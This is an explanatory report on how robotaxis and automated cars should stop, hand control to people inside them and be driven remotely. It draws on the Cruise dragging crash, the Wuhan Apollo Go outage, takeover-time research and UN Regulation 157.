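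Manual overrides are hard to protect from misuse. If remote staff have to unlock the controls, a thief posing as a police officer has to deceive them first, but real firefighters lose access when the mobile network fails. A physical key works without a network, though a department with hundreds of firefighters would need many copies and would eventually lose some. The better compromise is probably to let anyone with a key immobilize the car or move it at walking pace, and require remote approval for anything faster.

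Some misuse doesn't require a forged command. The California State Assembly notes that activists immobilized driverless cars in 2023 by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The ADS also has to stop for a person in its path, so anyone can stop a car by standing in front of it, including someone who is threatening the passenger. The passenger therefore needs a quick way to reach remote staff, who can call the police and look for a safe way out.

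## How should a vehicle stop, and when does stopping add danger?

Someone with the authority to stop a vehicle must also decide where and how it should stop. A car that brakes in its lane may avoid one collision but cause another. If it stops on an elevated road, its passengers may have no safe way to leave.

### Why a factory stop does not work on a road

When a factory machine becomes dangerous, a worker can press a red button to stop it. An international standard sorts the ways of stopping a machine into three categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* lists for the company's robot arms. Each category has a rough equivalent in a car.

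| Category | What the machine does | Equivalent in a car | Problem on a road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power at once | Shutting down the automation and the motor | The car keeps rolling and nothing steers it |
| 1 | Brakes under power, then cuts it | Braking to a stop, then shutting everything down | The cameras, hazard lights and voice link go off too |
| 2 | Brakes and keeps its power | Stopping with the automation ready to drive | The car may move off again unexpectedly |

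Cutting the power makes many stationary machines safe because the danger comes from their moving parts. But a moving car still needs steering and brakes, and once it has stopped, it is an obstacle to other road users. In October 2021, the software in a Pony.ai test car flagged a harmless rounding discrepancy as an error in the car's location and shut down the automation. The car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds, according to the California State Assembly.

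A robotaxi needs something closer to category 2, because its cameras, lights and voice link must stay on after it stops. In factories, however, engineers are not allowed to use category 2 to shut down a machine when there is danger, according to *Stop Category*, a guide by the sensor manufacturer wenglor. A machine that still has power can start again while someone is reaching into it. A car can reduce this risk by disconnecting the motor from the wheels and leaving everything else on.

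According to Schneider Electric, a risk assessment determines which kinds of stop a machine needs. Engineers can assess a lathe before anyone uses it, but the risk of stopping a car depends on where the car is at the time.

### Choosing a place to stop

A vehicle can brake hard, stop more gently in its lane, pull over to the shoulder or kerb, or drive on to a safer place. Hard braking is the right choice if someone steps out in front of the car. In most other cases, it endangers the people behind instead.

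Suppose a car is travelling at 67 mph (30 metres per second) with another car 45 metres behind it. If the first car brakes at 8 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road, and the second can brake equally hard, the driver behind has 1.5 seconds to react. If the first car slows at 3 m/s² instead, that driver has 4.3 seconds. Most drivers respond within 1.5 seconds to an obvious hazard straight ahead but take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected one at night, according to research cited by the engineering consultancy Exponent in a crash investigation that Cruise (2024) published. The gentler stop therefore leaves enough time, while the hard one may not.

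Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes that companies reported to California's DMV between 2018 and 2022, according to research cited by the California State Assembly. The figure doesn't show whether hard braking caused them, because drivers also run into cars waiting at a red light. California now requires companies to report hard braking by their test vehicles, but not by their commercial services, on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. These reports should help show which collisions followed hard braking.

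A stopped car is a hazard until it moves. If drivers take 2.5 seconds to react and then brake at 5 m/s², they need about 40 metres to stop from 25 mph, but about 165 metres from 67 mph. Drivers may see a car stopped just beyond a bend in time to stop on a city street but not on a freeway.

The risk of stopping in a lane also depends on how long the car will stay there. Suppose a car with a failing sensor could reach an exit in 30 seconds, while a recovery crew would take 20 minutes to get to it if it stopped in its lane. Stopping in the lane is safer only if each minute of driving is more than 40 times as dangerous as each minute of standing still.

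| Situation | Usually the better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An unidentified object ahead on a 25 mph street | Slow down and stop in the lane | Drivers behind can stop in a short distance |
| A sensor fault on a freeway | Slow down and drive to the shoulder or an exit | Fast traffic may not stop in time |
| The car is partly across a junction or railway crossing | Clear it before stopping | Cross traffic may hit the car, and a train cannot swerve |
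| A fault in a tunnel | Drive out if the car still can | There may be no shoulder, and rescuers have few ways in |
| A person may be under or against the car | Stay still | Any movement could injure them |

Cruise matched the type of stop to how much of the car's automation still worked. After a moderate fault, the car was to pull over. If the main automation had partly failed, a backup was to slow the car gradually and steer it clear of places such as junctions. If the main automation had failed completely, the car was to stop quickly in its lane.

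This order is sensible because a car that is less able to drive should not drive as far. But the order is based on the car's condition, and a car in good condition can still choose the wrong stop if its software misjudges its surroundings.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a downtown San Francisco street against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. Exponent reconstructed what the robotaxi did next.

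| Time from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.78 seconds before | The woman lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| 0.25 seconds before | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph and then runs over her |
| 1.78 seconds after | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 seconds after | It starts to pull over with her underneath |
| Within 5 seconds | Remote staff connect to the car |
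| 5.8 seconds after | Wheel slip causes the software to end the manoeuvre |
| 8.8 seconds after | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the woman. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points to Exponent's finding that the robotaxi would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she landed in its lane. Koopman and Exponent agree more closely on what followed the first stop. Exponent wrote that an attentive driver would have known the car had hit something and would have investigated before driving on.

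The car moved because of two errors. Its collision software misjudged the woman's position and classified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over, as programmed. After a frontal collision with a pedestrian, it should have made an emergency stop and stayed there. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it could have ended the pullover at once, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software kept searching for a better place to stop.

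The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. It ended the pullover only because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which it treated as a fault. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

Cruise's remote staff, contractors in Arizona, had no chance to prevent this. The car started moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped, without requiring anyone's approval. Even if an operator connected at the five-second mark, an instant stop command would have made little difference, because the car began to slow by itself less than a second later.

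Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation, led by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, never established exactly what the staff saw. According to notes from Cruise's internal review, one operator saw a "ped flung onto hood of AV" and heard the bumps, while another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either operator.

Remote staff could still have called for help. A bystander called 911 about two minutes after the crash, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors ever did. Emergency crews arrived about six minutes later and used the car's voice link to ask the remote staff to keep it still while they freed the woman. Keeping the car still was the most useful thing the staff could do, but it needed to be kept still before anyone had connected to it.

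Koopman suggests that public criticism of robotaxis for blocking streets may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the lane quickly. If so, a rule against blocking traffic can make crashes worse unless it leaves time to check for injured people. California's planned penalties for blocking first responders would leave that time, since they would apply only after 30 minutes.

The day after the crash, Cruise's leaders decided not to ground the fleet, and its chief executive reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Three weeks later, the company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023). The same fault would cause such collisions more often in a larger fleet. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo's fleet drove in February 2026, there would be one every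 2.5 to 25 weeks.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and wrote an update that would have kept the car still on 2 October. By then, California's DMV had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging.

### Waiting until someone has looked

By contrast, a Waymo car that hit a nine-year-old student in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 kept braking and stopped in its lane almost immediately, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The student fell, then got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

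A remote agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb a little further north, where it stayed until the police arrived. Nobody at Cruise had done the same. The car left the lane only after a person became involved.

The two crashes differ too much for a fair comparison of the two companies' software. The student in Santa Monica got up within moments and was easy to see, whereas the woman in San Francisco was under the car. The NTSB has not explained what the agent checked or what the car would have done if nobody had connected. Waymo has described a design in which a car pulls over after a collision whether or not a person has confirmed the crash. That design may make an exception for pedestrians, but one incident is not enough to show this.

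Koopman recommends that a car stay still after a collision until its operator or software knows where every vulnerable person is, including anyone who might be underneath. He thinks a brief wait for remote assistance is worth some disruption to traffic. The case for waiting is strong on city streets, where moving the car too soon may crush someone, while an unnecessary wait blocks a lane for a few minutes.

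The rule is harder to apply on a freeway. If two cars have collided at high speed and no pedestrian was involved, waiting in the lane exposes the passengers to a second crash, so pulling over is usually better. Cruise's software also distinguished between types of collision, but it relied on estimating where the object was at the moment of impact, when the car's sensors had a poor view of it.

A more cautious rule would use what the car detected earlier. If a person was close to the car in the seconds before a collision and the software can no longer locate them, the car should assume they are underneath and stay where it is. Cruise's robotaxi first detected the woman 38 seconds before the impact and still classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before it. This rule would have kept the car in place even though the software had the wrong collision type and the map was faulty.

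Someone then has to release the car. A remote agent needs a replay of the collision and every available camera view. The agent must also be able to answer "Cannot tell" if those views do not cover the ground beneath the car. In that case, or if the connection fails, the car should wait for a person at the scene. A fire or an approaching train could justify moving the car sooner, but only if there is clear evidence of the danger.

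### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads across Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). That was about a tenth of the fleet, which had more than 1,000 cars. Some stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). Several were hit from behind, but the police reported no injuries.

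*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes one passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. His 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. He repeatedly tried and failed to reach customer service, and after about half an hour he heard an automated message citing a "network issue". Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because of the heavy traffic. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded.

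Another passenger reached customer service within seconds by pressing the emergency button and then got out, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). A different passenger pressed the button several times, but the system ended each call, and the passenger had to ring the hotline more than 20 times, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

The police gave the preliminary cause as a "system failure", but several reports describe a built-in safety response. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) cites industry analysts who thought a communication fault or a software flaw might have triggered a "safe stop". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication breakdown between the cars and Baidu's central system was more likely than a failure of the driving software. In July, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日*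 (2026) gave a lost connection to the cloud as the cause but cited no source for this.

These explanations are compatible, since a central system may have failed and each car may then have responded as its engineers intended. In that case the response was badly designed, because it left passengers on fast roads when the cars might have been able to drive to an exit. Lu's car eventually left the main carriageway, which suggests that it could still move, though Wang does not say whether the software, a remote driver or someone at the scene moved it.

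Wuhan's transport bureau promised in April to publish the findings of an official investigation. San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* that China lifted a freeze on robotaxi permits in July. But in early September Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily. The lost connection therefore remains a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

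### What should a car do when it loses its connection?

A car that has lost its connection should arguably stop, because nobody can warn it, halt it or speak to its passengers. But mobile connections often fail in tunnels, so a car that stopped as soon as it lost contact could end up in one of the worst possible places to stop.

A car's response to a lost connection should depend on how long the connection has been down. If it drops for a few seconds, the car can keep driving. After a longer loss, the car should look for a place to stop out of traffic, as Waymo's and Aurora's vehicles are designed to do. On an elevated road, that may mean continuing to the next exit. The car should stop in its lane only if it can no longer drive safely. Driving on without a connection means that nobody can stop the car remotely for a minute or two, but this is less risky than leaving it in a traffic lane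 for two hours, unless its driving software has also failed.

If a whole fleet loses its connection, many cars may head for the same lay-by. The control centre cannot redirect them, so engineers have to prepare for this in advance, for example by storing several stopping places in each car and having it choose one at random.

凤凰网 reports that a draft of a mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June, requires an automated driving system to make a reasonable response on its own when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. The word "reasonable" is vague enough that a company could argue that stopping in a traffic lane qualifies.

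### Avoiding one shared point of failure

Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) argues that centralized cloud systems make robotaxis especially vulnerable to mass shutdowns. A company can limit the damage by dividing its fleet among several servers, so that one server's failure affects only some of the cars. It can also give each car a second connection for emergency calls and stop commands.

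A second connection helps much less if it depends on the same equipment as the first. Suppose each of two connections is down 0.1% of the time, or almost nine hours a year. If they fail independently, they are down together for about 32 seconds a year. If a tenth of each connection's downtime comes from a cause that affects both, such as a shared login server, they are down together for at least 53 minutes a year.

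The emergency calls in Wuhan may have failed for a similar reason, or because too many passengers called at once. A separate phone system would solve the first problem, but the second requires more people to answer calls.

Companies can test for hidden dependence on a server by switching it off while the cars are on a closed track. The cars should find a place to stop, and passengers should still be able to reach a person.

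### What a stop command should contain

California requires remote staff to be able to bring a car to a controlled stop in its current path. They need this command if the automation is about to cause a crash, but if it were their only command, they would have to leave a car stopped even on a level crossing or in a freeway lane.

An operator should therefore also be able to set a goal, such as "leave the freeway and stop" or "clear the junction and stop", and let the vehicle work out the steering and speed. The vehicle has a more current view of its surroundings than the operator, whose delayed video may not yet show a cyclist coming up beside it. It can also continue towards the goal if the connection fails after it receives the command.

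The vehicle should report where it plans to stop and how long it will take to get there. If the operator has told it to leave the freeway and the next exit is four miles away, stopping on the shoulder may be better. "Stop now" should remain a separate command that the vehicle cannot delay to look for a better place, because the operator may have seen someone under the car.

### Getting stopped cars moving again

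A company that has to recover 100 cars should start with the ones in the most danger. Cars on railway tracks, in tunnels or on fast roads come first, especially those with passengers. Cars that block emergency vehicles or other robotaxis come next. Staff also need to speak to passengers early. Passengers in Wuhan could open their doors but had to judge for themselves whether it was safer to stay inside or walk through traffic.

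Sending a person to every car is slow. If 20 crews each took 20 minutes per car, including travel, the last of 100 cars would wait an hour and 40 minutes, close to the longest delays in Wuhan. If 80 of the cars could drive themselves to the roadside once the fault was fixed, the crews could reach the other 20 in 20 minutes.

The company should release the 80 stopped cars in small groups. If it starts with five and the fault returns, only those five stop again, perhaps in worse places. Small groups also keep the cars from all contacting a recovering server at once. Before each car moves, its software or an agent has to check for passengers who have climbed out and police officers standing in front of it.

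When a company has too few crews, public employees often have to move its stalled cars. Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, quotes Mary Ellen Carroll, San Francisco's emergency management director, as saying that responders are becoming "default roadside assistance" for robotaxis. A police officer who is moving a stalled car is not available for emergencies.

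California's new reports on vehicle immobilizations will provide some evidence of how well companies do this work. Companies must report how long each car stood in its lane, how they tried to move it, whether it was on rail tracks or blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of their cars stopped at once. But the definition of an immobilization covers only cars that someone had to retrieve or drive, whether at the scene or remotely. Most of the stops Waymo's cars made in the San Francisco blackout would not count, however long they blocked the road, because the cars eventually drove on by themselves.

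A service should also restart in stages after such an outage. In August, people in some of Wuhan's outer districts could order Apollo Go cars again, although FintecDaily reports that users in one district waited a long time and did not get one. The service avoided the crowded central districts and main roads. Starting on quieter roads limits the harm if the fault returns, but outsiders cannot judge whether Baidu has fixed the fault until the company explains why the cars stopped.

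## How does a person inside the vehicle take over?

A person in the driver's seat can steer a stalled car out of a traffic lane without a data connection or a recovery crew. Driverless services have no such person, but some automated vehicles still carry someone who may have to drive.

### Who still rides along

Companies usually begin testing with safety drivers on board. According to Electrek, Waymo tested in Austin for six months with a safety driver and six months without before opening its service there in 2025. Some developers of automated trucks also keep a person in the cab. Tesla opened its Austin service in June 2025 with an employee, called a safety monitor, in the front passenger seat. California's DMV can now order a company that has removed people from its cars to put someone back in each one.

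Level 3 cars mostly belong to private owners, but they are relevant here because researchers have studied their users far more than they have studied safety drivers. A Level 3 user can wait for a takeover request, a signal to start driving that can be loud enough to interrupt a film, whereas a safety driver must notice trouble unaided because the software may miss it, as it did before the Tempe crash.

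### From the signal to steady control

Suppose that a Level 3 car on a motorway detects roadworks while its user is reading on a tablet. The user goes through roughly these steps, some of which overlap:

| Step | What the user does | What the car can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Hears, feels or sees the request | Only that it sent one |
| Looking up | Moves their eyes to the road | Direction of gaze |
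| Hands and feet | Puts the tablet down, holds the wheel and finds the pedals | Grip and pedal pressure |
| Understanding | Works out which lane is closing and what is coming up behind | Nothing directly |
| Choosing | Decides whether to brake or change lanes | Nothing until the user acts |
| Steady control | Drives without large corrections | Steering, braking and distance from other cars |

People put their hands on the wheel early in a takeover because doing so requires almost no knowledge of the traffic. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites findings that the time people need to get physically ready hardly changes between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. Understanding the traffic takes longer when there is more of it. A user can see where another car is with a glance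 in the mirror, but has to look longer to judge how fast it is approaching.

Liang and colleagues therefore measure takeover time up to the first deliberate input, usually when the driver turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake by more than 10%. This input marks only the start of manual driving. A driver who brakes sharply and then looks for the reason has a short takeover time but does not yet understand the scene well.

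### How long it takes

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest synthesis of takeover times. It combines 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition, from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown.

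Comparisons within the same experiments show what makes a difference:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the limit | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Reading or watching something without holding it | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
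| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. The size of the phone effect is also uncertain. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted for other differences between experiments, holding a device raised a typical takeover time from 2.15 to 2.71 seconds, a smaller increase than in the table. Both analyses support keeping phones out of people's hands if an urgent request is possible.

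People took over in an average of 2.25 seconds in urgent situations, compared with 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. This does not mean that longer warnings make people less capable, since people with time to spare may check their mirrors or adjust their seat first. A short takeover time can be a bad sign, because some studies found that rushed drivers braked or steered dangerously hard.

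Many laboratory results look better than a first takeover on the road would, because participants get practice. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, and people were about one second faster on their second takeover. Experiments also tend to shorten the wait before a takeover request. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology, the request came 30 to 60 seconds after automated driving began, and participants were told to respond promptly. A Level 3 user might go months without an unexpected request.

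Nearly all the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used simulators. Liang and colleagues compare those results with 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, which took about 1.14 seconds on average. The review treats this as a difference between simulators and real cars, but the drivers may have differed too. Someone testing a car for its manufacturer is probably already watching the road, while many simulator participants were busy with something else.

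### What an average hides

Suppose that 100 users receive a takeover request at 60 mph, or 26.8 metres per second. These invented times produce the same 2.72-second average as the meta-analysis:

| Users | Takeover time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2.2 s | 59 m |
| 8 | 5 s | 134 m |
| 2 | 17 s | 456 m |
| Average | 2.72 s | 73 m |

If the car requested a takeover 73 metres before the limit of what it could handle, ten of the 100 users would not yet be driving when it reached that limit. Ten seconds' notice, or 268 metres, would be enough for eight of those ten but not for the other two.

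If those two never respond and the researchers leave them out, the average falls to 2.43 seconds, even though the result is worse. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the studies they combined have this problem, because their averages left out people who failed to react. They also warn against using their figures to set a safe warning time, because crashes depend on the extreme cases.

Takeover times can be far from the mean even when nothing is wrong. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, cite an earlier study in which non-urgent takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

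The studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed suggest giving drivers 5 to 15 seconds of warning. On average, the suggested warning was 6 seconds longer than the takeover time, giving drivers time to understand the scene and act. More notice is not always better, because a driver who looks up and sees an ordinary road may treat the request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues favour adjusting the warning to the driver, for example by giving more time to someone holding a phone. A car could give a longer warning before a motorway exit, which it knows about in advance, but it cannot give 15 seconds' notice of a load that has just fallen off a truck.

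### Ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

The best-known legal lead time comes from the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers cars that drive themselves within a lane on motorways and similar roads. The original 2021 rules allowed this only up to 60 km/h. A new version raised the limit to 130 km/h in January 2023, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, a record of the amendments.

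Under that version, a car whose driver does not respond must wait at least ten seconds after starting its request before it begins a manoeuvre to stop. The car keeps driving in the meantime. At a steady 60 mph, the sequence would be:

| Time after the request | Distance covered | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | Shows a visual signal and adds sound, vibration or both |
| 4 s at the latest | 107 m | Makes the warning stronger and includes vibration |
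| 10 s at the earliest | 268 m | Starts to slow down, with its hazard lights on |
| 16.7 s | 358 m | Comes to a stop, if it brakes at 4 m/s² from the tenth second |

The regulation sets manufacturers a target of braking no harder than 4 m/s² in this manoeuvre, except briefly or after a severe failure. For an event known in advance, such as the car's exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before that point. In this example, that is at least 358 metres ahead, or more if the car brakes more gently.

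The road ahead may not stay clear for the full ten seconds. If something unexpected happens, the car has to send its request as soon as it detects the problem. A system approved for speeds up to 60 mph needs to detect obstacles only about 85 metres ahead, a distance it covers in just over three seconds at that speed. The car must therefore be able to brake for an obstacle by itself during the request. Braking at 5 m/s² from 60 mph, it would need 72 metres to stop.

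After a severe failure, such as a loss of power, the car may begin its stopping manoeuvre at once, so the person has the least time to take over when the automation is least able to help.

The ten-second rule may also become less important. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted global rules for automated driving systems in June. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the new regulation, number 185, relies more on a manufacturer's overall case for safety than on fixed tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) proposes exempting lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they are already approved under Regulation 185. A manufacturer using this route might have to justify its own lead time instead of meeting a fixed minimum.

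### Designing a request that people can act on

A car can prepare its user before it asks them to take over. Zhang and colleagues found that people responded about half a second sooner when they could anticipate a request, so a countdown to the motorway exit would probably help. Regulation 157 also requires the car to check that its user is still available. It must detect at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the past 30 seconds. If it detects fewer than two, it warns the user, and after 15 seconds of warning it must request a takeover. These checks can detect that someone has fallen asleep while the car can still drive safely.

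Adding sound to a visual takeover signal clearly improves it, because a person who is reading may not see a flashing symbol. Adding vibration too seems to do little to shorten the average response time. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues summarise, people on the phone took 2.56 seconds to respond to a visual signal, 2.11 seconds when it came with sound, and 2.22 seconds when it came with both sound and vibration. The last two results are too close to show a real difference. Vibration is still worth including for people who may not hear the sound because they are wearing headphones or playing loud music.

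A takeover request can also include the reason for it. A driver who sees "Right lane closed ahead" can start by checking for a gap on the left, instead of searching the whole scene as they would after "Take over". Regulation 157 requires a picture of hands on a steering wheel but makes explanatory text optional. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, people did not respond sooner when the signal indicated where a hazard was. Such signals could still help people choose the right action, which takeover time does not measure. The text has to be short, or the driver will be reading it instead of looking at the road.

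The car must switch off films and other distractions on its built-in screens as soon as it sends the takeover request. It cannot do this on a phone, even though holding a device is one of the things that most delay a takeover.

If nobody responds to a takeover request, Regulation 157 requires the car to stop in the safest place it can reach and then switch off its automation. The car may not move again without manual input, and the user must restart it before reactivating the automation. This prevents someone from sleeping through repeated requests. It also leaves a seriously ill user in a stationary car, so a fleet operator would need an alert that connects a remote agent to the voice link.

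### Who is driving now?

A person reaching for a dropped phone might knock the steering wheel or touch a pedal. If that switched off the automation, the car could be travelling at motorway speed with nobody driving. In the opposite error, the person believes they have taken over while the automation is still steering, and finds that the wheel resists them.

The United Nations regulation guards against accidental takeover. The off switch must require a deliberate action, such as a double press or a long press, and the car must make sure the driver is holding the wheel. If the driver brakes without holding the wheel, the car can slow down, but it issues a takeover request instead of switching the automation off. During a takeover request, the car can hand over control when the driver takes the wheel, if a camera or other sensor confirms that they are attentive.

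Each safeguard can delay a takeover that the driver intends. If the car ignored a pull on the wheel for the first half second, it would travel another 13 metres at 60 mph. Manufacturers can require less force or a shorter pull when the driver is paying attention, so a pull from someone watching the road can take effect sooner than the same pull from someone looking at their lap. However, the car may classify a driver as attentive because they are looking at the road, even if they have not yet noticed a closed lane ahead.

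The car must also make the change of control obvious. While the automation is on, a signal must be visible at the edge of the driver's view, such as on the rim of the steering wheel. The signal goes out when the automation switches off, and a sound accompanies the change unless the takeover request already included one. The car may not switch automatically to a lesser form of assistance that keeps steering or controlling its speed, so a driver who has just taken over doesn't have to work out which part of the driving the car is still doing.

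Taking over is much easier when the car is stationary, as it was when the police officer in Austin drove a Waymo car out of an ambulance's way. The officer had time to sit down and look around before moving off.

### Taking over without a request

Safety drivers get no signal to take over, so their work resembles that of people supervising Level 2 driver assistance. Wang and Zhou collected data on 16,446 real-road takeovers by 364 such drivers. They analysed 6,206 in which the driver stayed in the lane or kept following another vehicle, leaving out planned turns, lane changes and stops at red lights.

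In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to do so before the assistance switched off. A designer who measures the response only from disengagement would miss its start in these cases.

In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. Wang and Zhou found that in 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision (how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the driver took control than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off.

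This means that a safety driver has to act before the last possible moment. If the car were closing at 10 metres per second, it could lose up to 12 metres of its gap in those 1.2 seconds. The shrinking gap does not show that the drivers made things worse, because a closing gap keeps shrinking until the brakes have removed the difference in speed, whoever applies them.

Automatic emergency braking should stay on after a person takes over. Regulation 157 forbids cars from switching it off when their automation is deactivated.

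Wang and Zhou also found that drivers were more likely to take over when the vehicle ahead was growing larger in their view faster than the study's model of human braking predicted. This suggests that safety drivers should intervene when the car brakes later than they would, instead of waiting to see whether it brakes at all. But the recordings cover the road, the vehicle and the driver's inputs, not where the driver was looking, so they cannot show whether a driver who left the assistance on had judged the gap to be safe or had not noticed it closing.

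### A monitor in the passenger seat

Tesla's first safety monitors in Austin had fewer controls than a safety driver. Electrek reported in June 2025 that they had buttons to stop the car or make it pull over. Futurism describes a video in which a robotaxi was turning towards the kerb to drop off its passenger when a UPS truck began reversing into the same space. The monitor tapped "Stop In Lane" on the touchscreen, and the car stopped in time.

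Braking was the right response to the truck, so the monitor did not need a steering wheel. A stop button is less useful when the car is already in the wrong place. Fortune (2025) describes a video from the launch in which a robotaxi with a monitor on board hesitated at a junction and entered a lane meant for oncoming traffic. Stopping there could have left the car facing that traffic. Unlike a brake pedal, a touchscreen button also requires the monitor to look away from the road.

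Jalopnik's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxi Rollout Is About Looking Good And Little Else* describes a car that could not complete a left turn into a car park. The monitor got out in the middle of the road, walked round to the driver's seat and made the turn manually. Traffic was light, but changing seats this way would be dangerous on a busy road and impossible in a moving car.

Electrek (2025) argues that Tesla put its monitors in the passenger seat for appearances and that this made the service less safe. The driver's seat is safer, because a person there can brake, steer and accelerate. The size of the added risk is less clear, and Electrek later judged it modest while the cars kept to slower streets. Tesla moved the monitors to the driver's seat when the service expanded to highways in September 2025.

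*Tesla's Robotaxi Fleet Might Finally Be Driving Around Austin Unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reports that Tesla's Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors by August 2026. The following month, Tesla began carrying passengers there in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that NHTSA was in contact with the company about the rollout. According to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide*, passengers can press a Stop button on the ceiling to request that the car pull over immediately and to reach support staff. Nobody inside can steer the car to the kerb if it cannot pull over by itself.

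## How does a person take control from a distance?

When nobody inside a stuck car can drive it, the company has to send someone to the car or have a remote operator drive it away. The remote operator can start sooner, but has to rely on delayed video and cannot feel how the car is moving.

### When advice is not enough

Advice only helps if the ADS can act on it. A car will not follow even a well-drawn path if its software calculates that the gap is too narrow, cannot determine the car's position or has shut down after a fault. Someone then has to move the car by sending steering and speed commands that bypass the software's own plan.

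Sometimes a car must be moved before a recovery crew can arrive. In Austin, Axios noted, a police officer rather than a remote agent moved a Waymo car that was blocking an ambulance. An officer could not do that with a Tesla Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, so remote driving may be the only quick way to move one.

Shi and colleagues describe two forms of remote driving. In the continuous form, a person drives the whole trip remotely, without an automated driving system (ADS). In the event-based form, an ADS that meets a situation it cannot handle sends a request for a remote driver, who drives for a limited time or distance and then hands control back. Tesla's practice resembles the event-based form.

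### The takeover, step by step

Of the seven companies that Senator Markey questioned, only Tesla lets its operators drive cars directly. Tesla's letter lists several safeguards but not a complete procedure. A sound takeover would go through six steps:

1. The car stands still. Tesla gives two versions of this condition. In one answer, operators can take control at 2 mph or less, and in another they can start only from a standstill. A standstill is safer because the operator can look around before anything moves.

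2. Software checks the link and the car. Tesla verifies the connection quality and the health of the vehicle's systems before the car accepts a command. The check should cover several seconds, because a link that is fast on average can still freeze.

3. The operator studies the scene. This means looking at both sides of the car, the space behind it and the ground near its wheels, and replaying how it got stuck. Any passengers should hear that the car is about to move.

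4. The ADS grants control within limits. Tesla caps the speed at 10 mph, limits acceleration and may withhold some functions, depending on the car's situation. The operator's screen should now show clearly who is driving.

5. The operator moves the car, and the car brakes by itself if commands stop arriving. If it waits 0.3 seconds for a fresh command and then slows at 3 m/s², it stops within about 4.7 metres from 10 mph. The car should also discard late commands, since "turn left" may be wrong two seconds after the operator sent it. May Mobility's system already blocks expired commands, although nobody drives its vehicles remotely.

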